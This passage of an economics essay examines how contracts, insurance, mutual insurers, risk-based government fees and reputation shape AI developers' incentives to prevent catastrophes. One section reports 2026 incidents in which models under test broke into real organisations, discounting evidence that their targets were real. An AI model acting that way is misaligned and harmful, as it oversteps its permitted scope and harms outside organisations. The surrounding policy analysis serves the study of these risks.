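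Suppose the bank from the earlier example pays $2 million a year for its agent. If the agent made a $100 million mistake, the bank could recover at most $2 million under these terms, so it would bear at least 98% of the loss. If all of Anthropic's business customers claimed the maximum at once, Anthropic would owe them about a year's revenue. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A year at that rate would be about $33 billion, well below the $100 billion loss at which the developer in the worked example starts spending on care.

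Customers have the least protection when they use the newest products. OpenAI accepts no liability for "beta" services, which it releases for testing and which may not have the same security measures as finished ones. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, also make users responsible for what their AI agents do on their behalf and for supervising them in a way that suits the possible consequences. That is reasonable when a user gives an agent careless instructions, but less so when the agent does something nobody would expect from its instructions.

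Both companies also send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually confidential. If a bank won a claim over a faulty agent, the case might therefore do little to warn other customers or help insurers learn how often agents fail.

Large customers can often negotiate better terms than these standard ones. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 share prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Negotiated contracts are private, so outsiders cannot tell how many customers have obtained higher caps, or for what kinds of accident.

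### How the contracts divide the losses

A developer whose contracts cap damages may still have reason to protect its customers. A bank that knows about the risk pays less for the agent, so the developer gains by reducing the risk even if it doesn't cover the loss. The cap also makes sense because a single price that included full cover would make a small design studio pay for the bank's much larger risks.

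The terms matter more when customers cannot judge the risk for themselves, because a developer's promise to pay would then be evidence of how safe its product is. A developer that knew its agent had only a 0.1% chance of making the mistake could offer the bank full cover for $100,000 a year. A rival whose agent had a 1% chance would lose $900,000 a year on average by matching the offer. Car makers compete in this way with long warranties, but the published AI terms show no such competition over accidents.

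A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so other people keep whatever right they had to sue the developer, and the contract does not cap their claims. But the contract can determine who ultimately pays by including an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. Customers both give indemnities to developers and receive them. The table shows how OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms divide the main kinds of loss.

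| Loss | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| The customer loses business | The customer |
| The customer suffers other damage | The developer up to a year's fees, then the customer |
| A copyright owner sues the customer over what the model wrote | The developer, without a cap but with exceptions |
| A stranger sues the customer over a theft or injury | The customer |
| A stranger sues the developer over an application the customer built | With OpenAI, the customer. With Anthropic, the developer, unless the claim concerns the customer's data or a breach of the usage rules |
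| A stranger suffers harm from a criminal's use of the model | The developer if the stranger wins in court, otherwise the stranger |

OpenAI's customers must reimburse it for claims related to their applications, with no stated exception for flaws in OpenAI's own model. Courts, however, tend to read such clauses narrowly when the company seeking reimbursement was at fault. OpenAI can still have some reason to make its models safer under this clause. A bank that has to reimburse OpenAI for other people's losses will pay more for a model that is less likely to cause them, and if the customer is a start-up that cannot pay, the cost stays with OpenAI.

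Customers and developers have reason to negotiate over a third party's losses only if the third party could win a claim for them. If the claim would fail because the victim cannot trace the harm or because courts do not compensate lost business, neither the customer nor the developer would have to pay. The price of the model therefore reflects third parties' losses only to the extent that courts would award them, and after a catastrophe courts may award only a small fraction.

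### When an indemnity covers strangers

Copyright is an important exception. Authors are not parties to the contract between Anthropic and a business, but if an author sues the business over text that Claude wrote, Anthropic will defend the case and pay the judgment. The contract's cap on damages does not apply to this promise. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to stop the model from copying protected work.

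By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Adobe, Google, OpenAI and others had made similar promises, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Users of free versions generally got no protection. The promises leave customers some reason to be careful. OpenAI will not pay if the customer should have known the output was likely to infringe a copyright, or ignored its filters and citation features.

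Business customers worried about copyright claims, and within a few months the leading developers had agreed to bear that risk. This is the best evidence for the optimists' view of contracts. But customers had a clear reason to ask, because copyright owners were already suing and the law sets minimum damages. Developers had also chosen the training data themselves, so they could hardly blame their customers for it.

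Customers could also ask developers to indemnify them against accidents. Suppose a bank's AI agent has a 1% chance each year of letting thieves take $2 billion from other banks, and those banks could recover the money by suing the bank that used the agent. If the developer had indemnified that bank, the risk would cost the developer an average of $20 million a year, and it would be willing to spend up to $10 million a year to halve the risk. Without the indemnity, the bank would have to know about the risk and bargain for a lower price to give the developer the same incentive.

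Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities. These may just be the copyright promises in its standard terms. They would be much more relevant to catastrophic risk if Anthropic has also agreed to cover large customers against claims over cyberattacks or injuries, because an uncapped promise can cost the company everything it owns.

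Even a generous indemnity covers only claims against a customer. If a terrorist uses a chatbot subscription to help make a pathogen, no business customer faces a lawsuit for the developer to take over. The terrorist owes the developer an indemnity for breaking the usage rules, but it is worthless. Contracts can therefore cover some accidents that happen while a business is using a model, but they add almost no protection against misuse by individuals or a model that escapes before anyone has bought it.

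### How a premium can reward care

Insurance could reach some of the harm that contracts miss. A start-up with $1 billion of assets might have a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 billion accident, and a testing programme might halve that chance for $10 million a year. Since the owners can lose only $1 billion, halving the chance is worth just $5 million a year to them, so they don't buy the tests. If the start-up had to carry $5 billion of insurance, and the insurer charged exactly its expected loss, the premium would be $50 million a year without the tests and $25 million with them. The company would then have a reason to buy the tests before any accident happened, because spending $10 million a year would cut its premium by $25 million from the next renewal.

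The insurer must be able to see whether the company really does the tests. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the company has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because somebody else now pays for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout describes several ways for insurers to limit it:

- leaving the customer to pay the first part of any loss;
- pricing each customer's risk individually;
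- inspecting the customer, or requiring certain precautions as a condition of cover;
- refusing claims that result from gross negligence.

Insurers can also fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules, since both reduce claims. Trout calls it a "net regulatory effect" when these efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. In some industries, insurers have enforced safety codes and audited their customers' risk management. In others, they have underpriced coverage to win business, or encouraged paperwork that would help customers in court without making anyone safer. Trout expects the best results for catastrophic accidents that hurt people who are not customers.

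### What insurers need

Insurers usually estimate risk from past losses, and there have been none from AI catastrophes. If ten developers had each operated for three years without a catastrophe, a statistician could say with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance per developer was below about 10%. The fair annual premium for $20 billion of cover could then be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly $2 billion.

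Insurers also depend on their customers' losses not all coming in the same year. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will very rarely exceed $130 million. But if all the customers run the same AI model and fail together, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is still $100 million, but an insurer with $130 million in hand would go bankrupt in the bad year. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could afford a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not an error by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

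Insurers' need to hold capital also weakens a developer's incentive to reduce risk. Suppose an insurer sells $20 billion of cover to the $900 billion developer in the worked example, which has a 0.33% chance of disaster each year. The insurer's expected payment is $67 million a year. But if it keeps $20 billion available, and its investors want an extra 5% a year for risking that money, it must charge another $1 billion a year. A developer that halved its risk would save $33 million on an annual premium of more than $1 billion, or about 3%. The insurer can reduce the capital charge by using the same money to back policies against hurricanes and earthquakes, which rarely strike in the same year. This is harder with AI because a large accident could also bring claims on many other policies and lower the value of the insurer's investments.

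Even if the premium matched the developer's risk exactly, $20 billion of insurance would raise the developer's spending on care only from $2 billion to $2.03 billion a year.

### The insurance on sale in 2026

Many business policies were written before generative AI and do not mention it. Insurers call this exposure "silent AI", because they might have to pay for AI accidents that they never priced. To avoid this, some have started to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026. One removes cover for injuries, property damage and defamation arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use or development of AI.

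These exclusions have some safety benefit, because a company that has to bear its own AI losses has more reason to choose a safe model and to ask the developer for an indemnity. But people harmed by a small company may be unable to collect compensation from either the company or an insurer.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats insurers' retreat mainly as an obstacle to the use of AI. It proposes four policy measures to build a healthy market in AI insurance, which could speed up adoption. Such a market would probably help compensate victims of ordinary errors, but it would not necessarily make catastrophes less likely. This is because more companies would rely on AI systems, and the cheapest way for an insurer to enter the market is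 to cover small errors and exclude disasters.

Most of the new policies cover small errors. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected, such as a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits AI agents and insures the businesses that sell or use them. These policies can improve everyday reliability, but their coverage limits are in the millions or tens of millions of dollars.

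AI developers have trouble buying enough insurance. Criddle and Harris (2025) reported in the *Financial Times* article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims. Some of the article's sources said that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, but another said it had much less. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive can help a company set aside money for claims, but no outsider then judges how careful the company is.

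Trout estimates that the market might assemble at most $20 billion of commercial cover for one company, almost 70 times OpenAI's reported cover. That estimate may be generous. Commercial insurers have almost 70 years of experience with nuclear power, and the law requires American plant operators to buy as much liability cover as they can get on reasonable terms, yet insurers provide only $500 million for each site.

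The richest developers could pay $20 billion without insurance. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so the cash might be gone by the time victims won a case. Insurance avoids this problem because the company can't spend the insurer's money.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that individual insurers, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity and expertise to cover a catastrophic one. Companies have a legal incentive to include every possible warning in a prospectus, since shareholders may sue over risks left out. But the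 warning is consistent with the size of the industry. American property and casualty insurers together have a little over $1 trillion of capital, about a tenth of the harm in the worked example, and that capital must also cover fires, storms and car accidents.

Anthropic's prospectus also discloses that the company's insurance did not pay the whole $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that its cover for directors and officers is becoming more expensive, according to *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* (Sellers, 2026). In the same article, the head of cyber insurance at Liberty, another insurer, calls the prospectus's warning about catastrophes "a signal". If other insurers agree, developers may find cover even harder to get.

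Semafor offers a more hopeful comparison with cyber insurance. Insurers lost heavily on cyberattacks in the 2010s because they had little history to go on. They then raised premiums, narrowed their cover and built better models of the risk, and the market recovered. But they narrowed their cover partly by excluding the worst events. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. If AI insurance follows the same path, developers will be able to buy good cover for frequent losses, but the largest risks will stay uninsured.

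### An insurer that the developers own

A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. Members pay premiums into a common fund and may have to pay more if claims exhaust it. The oldest in the United States, the Philadelphia Contributionship, has insured houses against fire since 1752. It inspected houses before insuring them because the other members would pay if one burned down.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual for the leading AI developers. The mutual would set safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. The article repeats the complaint that courts are too slow and adds that most cases settle without experts investigating what went wrong. All three authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so they have an interest in AI insurance,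 though Trout had made much of the argument earlier in an academic paper.

In that paper, Trout wants Congress or the states to require insurance only for catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies exclude, and only from a few major developers. A single specialised mutual, owned by the developers, would insure them all. If several insurers competed, they might win customers by asking fewer questions, and none would want to pay for research that its rivals could use. Trout would also ban developers from using captives, which are insurers that cover only their owner. Developers are unlikely to set up a mutual without a mandate, since Shavell's model predicts that companies unable to pay for a disaster will not choose to insure against it.

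A mutual insurer would still have trouble paying a large claim. With five members, a $200 billion claim would cost each of them $40 billion, and because they use similar methods, several might have accidents at around the same time. In the worked example, $200 billion of cover priced to each member's risk would raise a $900 billion developer's spending on care from $2 billion to only $2.3 billion a year.

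Pooling research might reduce the risk more than insurance cover would. If shared methods halved the cost of care, the same developer would spend less, about $1.6 billion a year, but the chance of a disaster would fall from 0.33% to 0.24%. The $200 billion of cover would lower it only to 0.30%. Nobody knows how much a mutual would reduce the cost of care, but this suggests that its inspectors and researchers would matter more than its ability to pay claims.

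Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring catastrophic AI risk. When the first commercial reactors opened in the 1950s, insurers had no accident record, and none would take the risk alone. They formed pools that offered $60 million of cover for each reactor, the largest amount offered until then, and sent engineers to inspect the plants. So a lack of past disasters does not stop insurers from offering cover, but it does seem to limit the amount.

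Some utilities later formed mutuals as well, one in 1973 to insure damage to their own plants and another in 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to cover the cost of replacing lost electricity. The two merged into Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which can demand extra payments from its members after a large loss. NEIL requires them to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body, and uses the institute's ratings when it sets premiums. Dattani, Trout and Kvist want a system much like this for AI. American plants had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the decades after Three Mile Island, but it is hard to say how much NEIL contributed, because the government also tightened its rules and operators gained experience.

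NEIL, the nuclear utilities' mutual insurer, covers its members' own losses, while separate pools cover the public's claims. A reactor accident does enormous damage to the reactor's owner. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, of which the owner's property insurance paid $300 million. The pools paid about $71 million for claims from the public. Even a utility that ignored harm to the public would have had a strong reason to prevent another such accident, and the other members of its mutual would have had reason to check on it.

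*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), by the economist Catherine Hausman, examines reactor safety after American states opened their electricity markets to competition. Many utilities sold their reactors to companies that earned more when the plants ran and lost more when they stopped. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners, but Hausman found that safety did not get worse and may have improved, probably because precautions that prevent accidents also prevent expensive shutdowns.

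An AI catastrophe, such as a pathogen or a wave of cyberattacks, might kill many people and leave the developer's data centres intact. The developer would then suffer only through lawsuits, lost customers and government action. A mutual for AI companies would therefore have to insure outsiders' losses from the start, and its members would care about one another's safety only as much as they expected victims to win compensation. The nuclear record shows that a mutual can enforce standards among companies that fear the same accident, but it is weaker evidence that one would work where most of the harm falls on other people.

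### Government cover with risk-based fees

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover the largest losses if private insurers cannot. Developers would have to buy cover from the state, which would charge each one a fee in proportion to the risk it created and spend the money on safety research. The main purpose of the fee is to change what developers do before a disaster, so the state would not need to hold $10 trillion.

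In the worked example, a disaster does $9.1 trillion more harm than the developer, which is worth $900 billion, can pay for. An accurate fee would be about $30 billion a year at the developer's present level of care. Raising its spending on care from $2 billion to $3 billion would reduce the fee by $7.6 billion, so the developer would keep raising its spending until it reached $9 billion, the best level for society. The fee works even for human extinction, because the developer pays it before the disaster.

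Measuring the risk is the hard part. Trout suggests surveying experts, including the developers' own, with a scoring method that the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. People tend to think their own view is more common than others expect, so under certain assumptions they earn the most by answering honestly. This could discourage experts from hiding their beliefs, but it cannot make those beliefs accurate. If a lower estimate saved a developer billions of dollars, the developer would also have a strong reason to influence its employees' answers.

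A poor government estimate of the risk would be better than none, as with juries' estimates. If the government thought the risk was a tenth of its true size, the developer would spend about $3.3 billion a year on precautions and the chance of a disaster would fall to 0.24%.

Governments that covered catastrophes in the past seldom based their charges on risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the United States originally promised up to $500 million for each accident beyond what private insurers would pay. It charged reactor operators $30 a year for each megawatt of heat their reactors could produce, or about $90,000 a year for a large reactor. The fee did not depend on how careful an operator was, so it gave operators no reason to become safer. It looked adequate because the government never had to pay a claim for a commercial reactor. The government later withdrew from most of this role, when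 the operators began to guarantee one another's losses.

Deposit insurance is a better test of risk-based fees. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charged every American bank the same rate until 1993, when it began to charge weaker banks more. But from 1996 to 2006, more than nine in ten banks paid nothing, because Congress did not let the agency charge well-rated banks while its fund was at its target level. The fund ran out in 2009, during the financial crisis. Congress ended the fees for most banks when failures became rare, even though regulators had hundreds of past failures from which to estimate the risk. An AI agency would start with no past failures, and would have to defend a fee of billions of dollars in a year when nothing had gone wrong.

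## Reputation and lost customers

Contracts and insurance leave most of the harm from a catastrophe uncovered, but a developer can also lose a lot of money when customers leave, even if it owes no one compensation. A bank that reads about an AI agent emptying accounts elsewhere can switch to another developer the following week, without hiring a lawyer or proving what went wrong. Optimists therefore see the fear of losing customers as the quickest and cheapest incentive for a developer to be careful.

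### What a seller loses by cheating

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a company will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. Buyers in their model can't check quality before they pay, so a company can make extra money by selling something worse at the same price, until every buyer finds out and stops trusting it. The company stays honest if its future profits from trusting customers are worth more than the one-off gain from cheating.

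If a company earns $10 million a year for ever by being honest, and the interest rate is 5%, its profits after this year are worth $200 million today. Cheating brings one good year and nothing afterwards, so it pays only if that year's profit is more than $210 million, or 21 times the honest figure.

The theory implies that a company will cheat if rivals push its price down to what the product costs to make, because it then has no future profits to lose. Buyers have to pay a bit more than cost to keep sellers honest. Trout reports that in later models, too, reputation protects buyers less as more companies compete and their products become more alike. Customers can switch between AI developers' products fairly easily, and the leading start-ups still lose money. But investors in these start-ups are paying for profits they expect later, which a developer would lose if its customers stopped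 trusting it.

A bigger difficulty is that buyers in Klein and Leffler's model always find out when quality falls. A hamburger chain that switches to cheaper meat will hear about it within days, but a developer that drops a precaution against a rare disaster may notice no difference for decades. Suppose a developer worth $900 billion could save $1 billion a year by dropping a precaution, that this would raise the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and that every customer would leave after a disaster. The developer's expected loss would be $900 million a year, which is $100 million less than it would save. If customers could see the change immediately and left, the developer would keep the precaution.

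### The commercial case for control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect businesses to adopt AI gradually, as they did electricity, and to keep people in charge of it. They argue that a system its owner can't control makes too many mistakes to be worth using for anything important, so a developer that wants to sell to hospitals or banks has to make its systems controllable. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that competition made social media worse for society, and they want regulators to step in where commercial incentives fall short.

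One of their examples is self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records have fallen behind. The best-known victims were bystanders rather than customers. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona, and Uber sold its self-driving unit two years later. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

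Both outcomes had much more to do with officials than with passengers. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests within days. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after its accident, partly because officials believed the company had misled them about what happened. Harming strangers hurt both companies because officials could forbid them to drive. Officials have much less power over American AI developers, which need no permit to release a model.

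Customers can discipline a developer for a failure only if the failure harms or alarms them. If a developer's agent damages a hospital's systems, a bank that uses the same model has good reason to worry about its own systems. The bank has less reason to worry if a terrorist uses the developer's chatbot to help make a pathogen, because its own work with the model is as safe as it was before.

Staff may react to a disaster even if customers don't. Askell and colleagues note that employees at technology companies have shown how much they care about the social effects of what they build. The best AI researchers can also easily find other jobs, so a developer that caused a disaster might lose them before it lost its customers.

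### What investors expect after misconduct

Economists use share prices to measure the value of reputation. When news of misconduct comes out, the fall in a company's value, adjusted for market movements, reflects the total cost that investors expect. Subtracting fines, damages and clean-up bills gives an estimate of the business investors expect the company to lose.

Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott applied this method in 1993 to 132 cases of alleged or proven fraud by companies between 1978 and 1987. Lost reputation accounted for over 90% of the cost to the companies, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova of a later study by the same economists. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined companies that had misled investors in their accounts. Lost reputation made up two thirds of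 the fall in these companies' value and was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. Most of the rest was value that the false accounts had added, which disappeared once investors saw the true figures.

These companies had cheated people they did business with. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) studied 478 breaches of environmental rules between 1980 and 2000, where most of the victims were outsiders. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% on the first reports of an allegation, but legal costs could explain the fall. Where the penalties were known, they averaged 2.26% of the company's value, more than its shares lost. Mirova reports that when cases first disclosed at settlement are left out, reputation might account for about a fifth of the loss, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The losses rose with the size of the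 fine and did not depend on the type of harm. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed these results and found no significant loss of reputation in more recent cases.

American cases are hard to measure because the news often comes out over several years. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) largely avoids this problem by studying Britain. From 2001 to early 2011, British financial regulators normally said nothing about an investigation until they had finished it and set the penalty, and shareholders there almost never sued. Investors therefore learned everything in one announcement. Armour, Mayer and Polo began with 341 cases and kept the 40 that involved listed companies and had no leaks or other news that could distort the result.

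In the 26 cases where a company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable financial products, its shares fell by 2.62% over three days. In the other 14 cases, the company had wronged outsiders, for example by doing too little to stop money laundering, and its shares rose by 0.24%, which is not statistically different from zero. Across all 40 cases, lost reputation cost companies nearly nine times as much as the fines and compensation.

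Studies from two countries, covering different decades and types of misconduct, therefore suggest that investors expect customers to leave a company that cheats them but stay with one that harms other people. The evidence is weaker for catastrophes. Fourteen cases is a small sample, and some involved little more than failures to report transactions properly. Few polluters in the American data caused harm on the scale of a catastrophe, and customers who stay with a company fined for dumping chemicals might leave one that caused 10,000 deaths.

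Still, reputational losses would have to be much larger than in these studies to make the developer in the worked example spend on care. A fall of 2.62% would cost a $900 billion developer about $24 billion, but the developer starts spending only when it would lose $100 billion, or 11% of its value.

A real disaster can cost a company that much. In December 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of nearby residents. Union Carbide, the American company that controlled the plant, lost more than a quarter of its stock market value within weeks. But investors had good reason to fear enormous damages in American courts, so the fall is weak evidence about whether they expected customers to leave. The case ended up in India, and the company settled for $470 million in 1989.

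### After the test intrusions of 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during tests. Besides OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reported four incidents between July and September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real. Meta confirmed a similar incident (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026), and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

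The published figures show no rush of customers to leave. At the end of October, Alphabet said the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. Anthropic went ahead with its stock-market filing. Fortune reported that OpenAI's revenue was almost flat from September to the end of November. Some customers may have been put off, but they may equally have preferred a rival's new model.

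None of this measures what the incidents cost the companies. Strong growth over a year can include a bad month, and nobody knows how fast the companies would have grown without the incidents. The half-year revenue figures in Anthropic's prospectus end a month before its first disclosure. Customers who wanted to leave had few alternatives, since four of the largest developers had admitted to similar incidents within a few weeks. Customers may also have judged, reasonably, that the incidents did little damage and that a developer that reports its own failures is safer than one that doesn't.

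The strongest reaction came from Washington, where the break-ins led to the Senate hearing and the liability bills of that autumn. Politicians were alarmed for people who were not customers, much as Arizona's governor had been. If Congress passes strict rules as a result, the damage to developers' reputations will cost them money after all, but probably the same amount whether or not they were careful.

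### Grok and the Pentagon

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to turn photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million such images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The customers and the victims were unusually distinct, since the users got the pictures they had asked for and the women in them had often never used Grok. The episode was not a catastrophic failure in the sense used here, however, because the harm was spread over many separate images.

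Indonesia and Malaysia soon blocked Grok temporarily, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. Critics said this sold the abuse as a premium feature. About a week later, xAI said it had stopped Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes.

Investors and large customers seemed untroubled. On 6 January, in the middle of the scandal, xAI announced it had raised $20 billion. Within a week Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks. In February Musk's SpaceX bought xAI at a reported value of $250 billion, slightly above the valuation reported in January.

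The scandal may still have cost xAI money. Investors had probably agreed to the funding before the scandal began, and Musk controlled both sides of the SpaceX deal, so no independent buyer set the price. If banks and hospitals quietly ruled out Grok, there would be no public record of it. However, xAI had promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals, and a company may lose less when it fails at something it never promised. Askell and colleagues cite work by Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild, who found that American car makers with better reputations suffered more in the market after recalls.

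A developer can also lose business by refusing what a powerful customer wants. Anthropic has built its reputation on safety, and in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models after it refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that a federal court largely sided with the company in August, but that an appeals panel in September upheld the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins, and that customers may delay or forgo purchases.

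The dispute also shows that ordinary buyers sometimes care about more than their own safety. Within days of Trump's order, Anthropic's chatbot Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Free downloads bring in little money, and the publicity must have helped, but many of the people who downloaded Claude were evidently rewarding Anthropic for a stand that did nothing for them personally.

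### One operator's accident

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers know which company sold them each product. They note that when buyers can't tell companies apart, one company's bad product reduces future sales for the whole industry. Similarly, when the public judges a technology by its worst accident, that accident hurts every company selling the technology.

The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, released little radiation, and most studies have found no measurable effect on public health. Federal regulators nevertheless stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year and ordered expensive changes at plants nationwide, including those of utilities that had never had a serious accident. The accident explains only part of the industry's troubles, since utilities had already almost stopped ordering reactors because costs were rising and demand was weak. After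 the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for years, whoever owned them. Trout adds that the major nuclear accidents strengthened anti-nuclear movements in Germany and Switzerland.

American reactor owners realised they were "hostages of each other", a phrase Trout quotes. This gave them a reason to set up their own inspectors, but also to keep quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out in court. Other reactor owners pressed them to settle, and they did. The settlement protected the industry's reputation whether or not anyone learned from the evidence.

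The owners were also late to set up serious inspections. Their liability for one another's largest accidents, which began in 1975, had not been enough to make them do it. Trout also stresses that federal regulators backed the inspectors with the power to revoke licences, and cites scholars who think the threat of stricter rules has kept the system working.

Other chemical companies' shares fell along with Union Carbide's after Bhopal, and in 1988 the American industry adopted a safety code called Responsible Care. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. At the time the code had no effective penalties, so a company could benefit from its reputation without following it.

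AI developers have the same temptation to free-ride. If a disaster caused by one of the five $900 billion developers in the joint liability example halved the value of all five, the developer responsible would lose $450 billion and its rivals a combined $1.8 trillion, but it would count only its own loss when deciding what to spend on care. Trout thinks a bad enough accident could cause an "AI winter", in which investment dries up for everyone. Rivals might even gain from a smaller accident, as Waymo did when Cruise's robotaxis disappeared from San Francisco.

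Good intentions would not be enough to prevent this. Trout points to the "unilateralist's curse", a term from philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg for cases where one mistaken actor is enough to cause harm. If ten well-meaning developers each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one released it would be about 40%. Checking one another's models would reduce that risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded in 2023, could host these checks, though Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling the nuclear inspectors.

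### When the company would not survive

Reputational damage, like a lawsuit, can't cost a developer more than it is worth. If causing ten thousand deaths would already put it out of business, its customers can't punish it more severely for causing ten million.

Smaller incidents don't have this problem, and there are more of them. In the earlier example of damages for near misses, there were 50 near misses for every disaster. Suppose customers reacted to each one as they seem to when a company wrongs them directly, so that it cost the $900 billion developer about $24 billion, the 2.62% from the British study. With no care at all, the developer would have a 50% chance of a near miss each year, and its best choice, in billions of dollars, would be

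x = √(0.01 × 900 + 0.5 × 24) − 1 ≈ 3.6.

The developer would spend $3.6 billion a year on precautions instead of $2 billion, which would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.33% to 0.22%. The near misses would affect its spending more than the disaster would, although each near miss would cost it less than a thirtieth as much.

This depends on the same precautions preventing both kinds of event, and on customers reacting to incidents that harmed somebody else. The British study and the events of autumn 2026 both give reason to doubt that customers would react. The argument also depends on customers hearing about the incidents. Anthropic itself disclosed its four break-ins, and if customers had left because of them, the next developer to find such an incident would have had a reason to keep quiet. Customers can punish near misses without discouraging disclosure only if developers must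 report them, and California's law did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach.

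## Why unprecedented disasters are underestimated

Courts, contracts, insurers and customers can change how much a developer would lose in a disaster. That matters little if the developer thinks the disaster won't happen. In the worked example, the $900 billion developer spends $2 billion a year on care because it correctly believes that it would face a 1% yearly chance of disaster without any. If it thought the chance was a ninth of that, its best choice in billions of dollars would be

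x = √(0.01 × 900 / 9) − 1 = 0.

It would spend nothing, and the true chance would stay at 1%.

A company that stood to lose the full $10 trillion would still spend $2.3 billion a year on prevention if it underestimated the probability by the same factor of nine. The $900 billion developer stops spending altogether because it counts only 9% of the harm and a ninth of the probability, and so acts as if the expected harm were a hundredth of its true size.

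### Banks that forgot about defaults

The usual explanation for errors this large comes from banking. In the 1970s the biggest American banks lent heavily to a few developing countries, and in August 1982 Mexico could not keep up its debt payments. That December, the nine major banks' loans to Brazil averaged 49% of their capital, and their loans to Mexico averaged 45%. Eight of the ten largest banks had lent more than their total shareholders' equity to five struggling countries.

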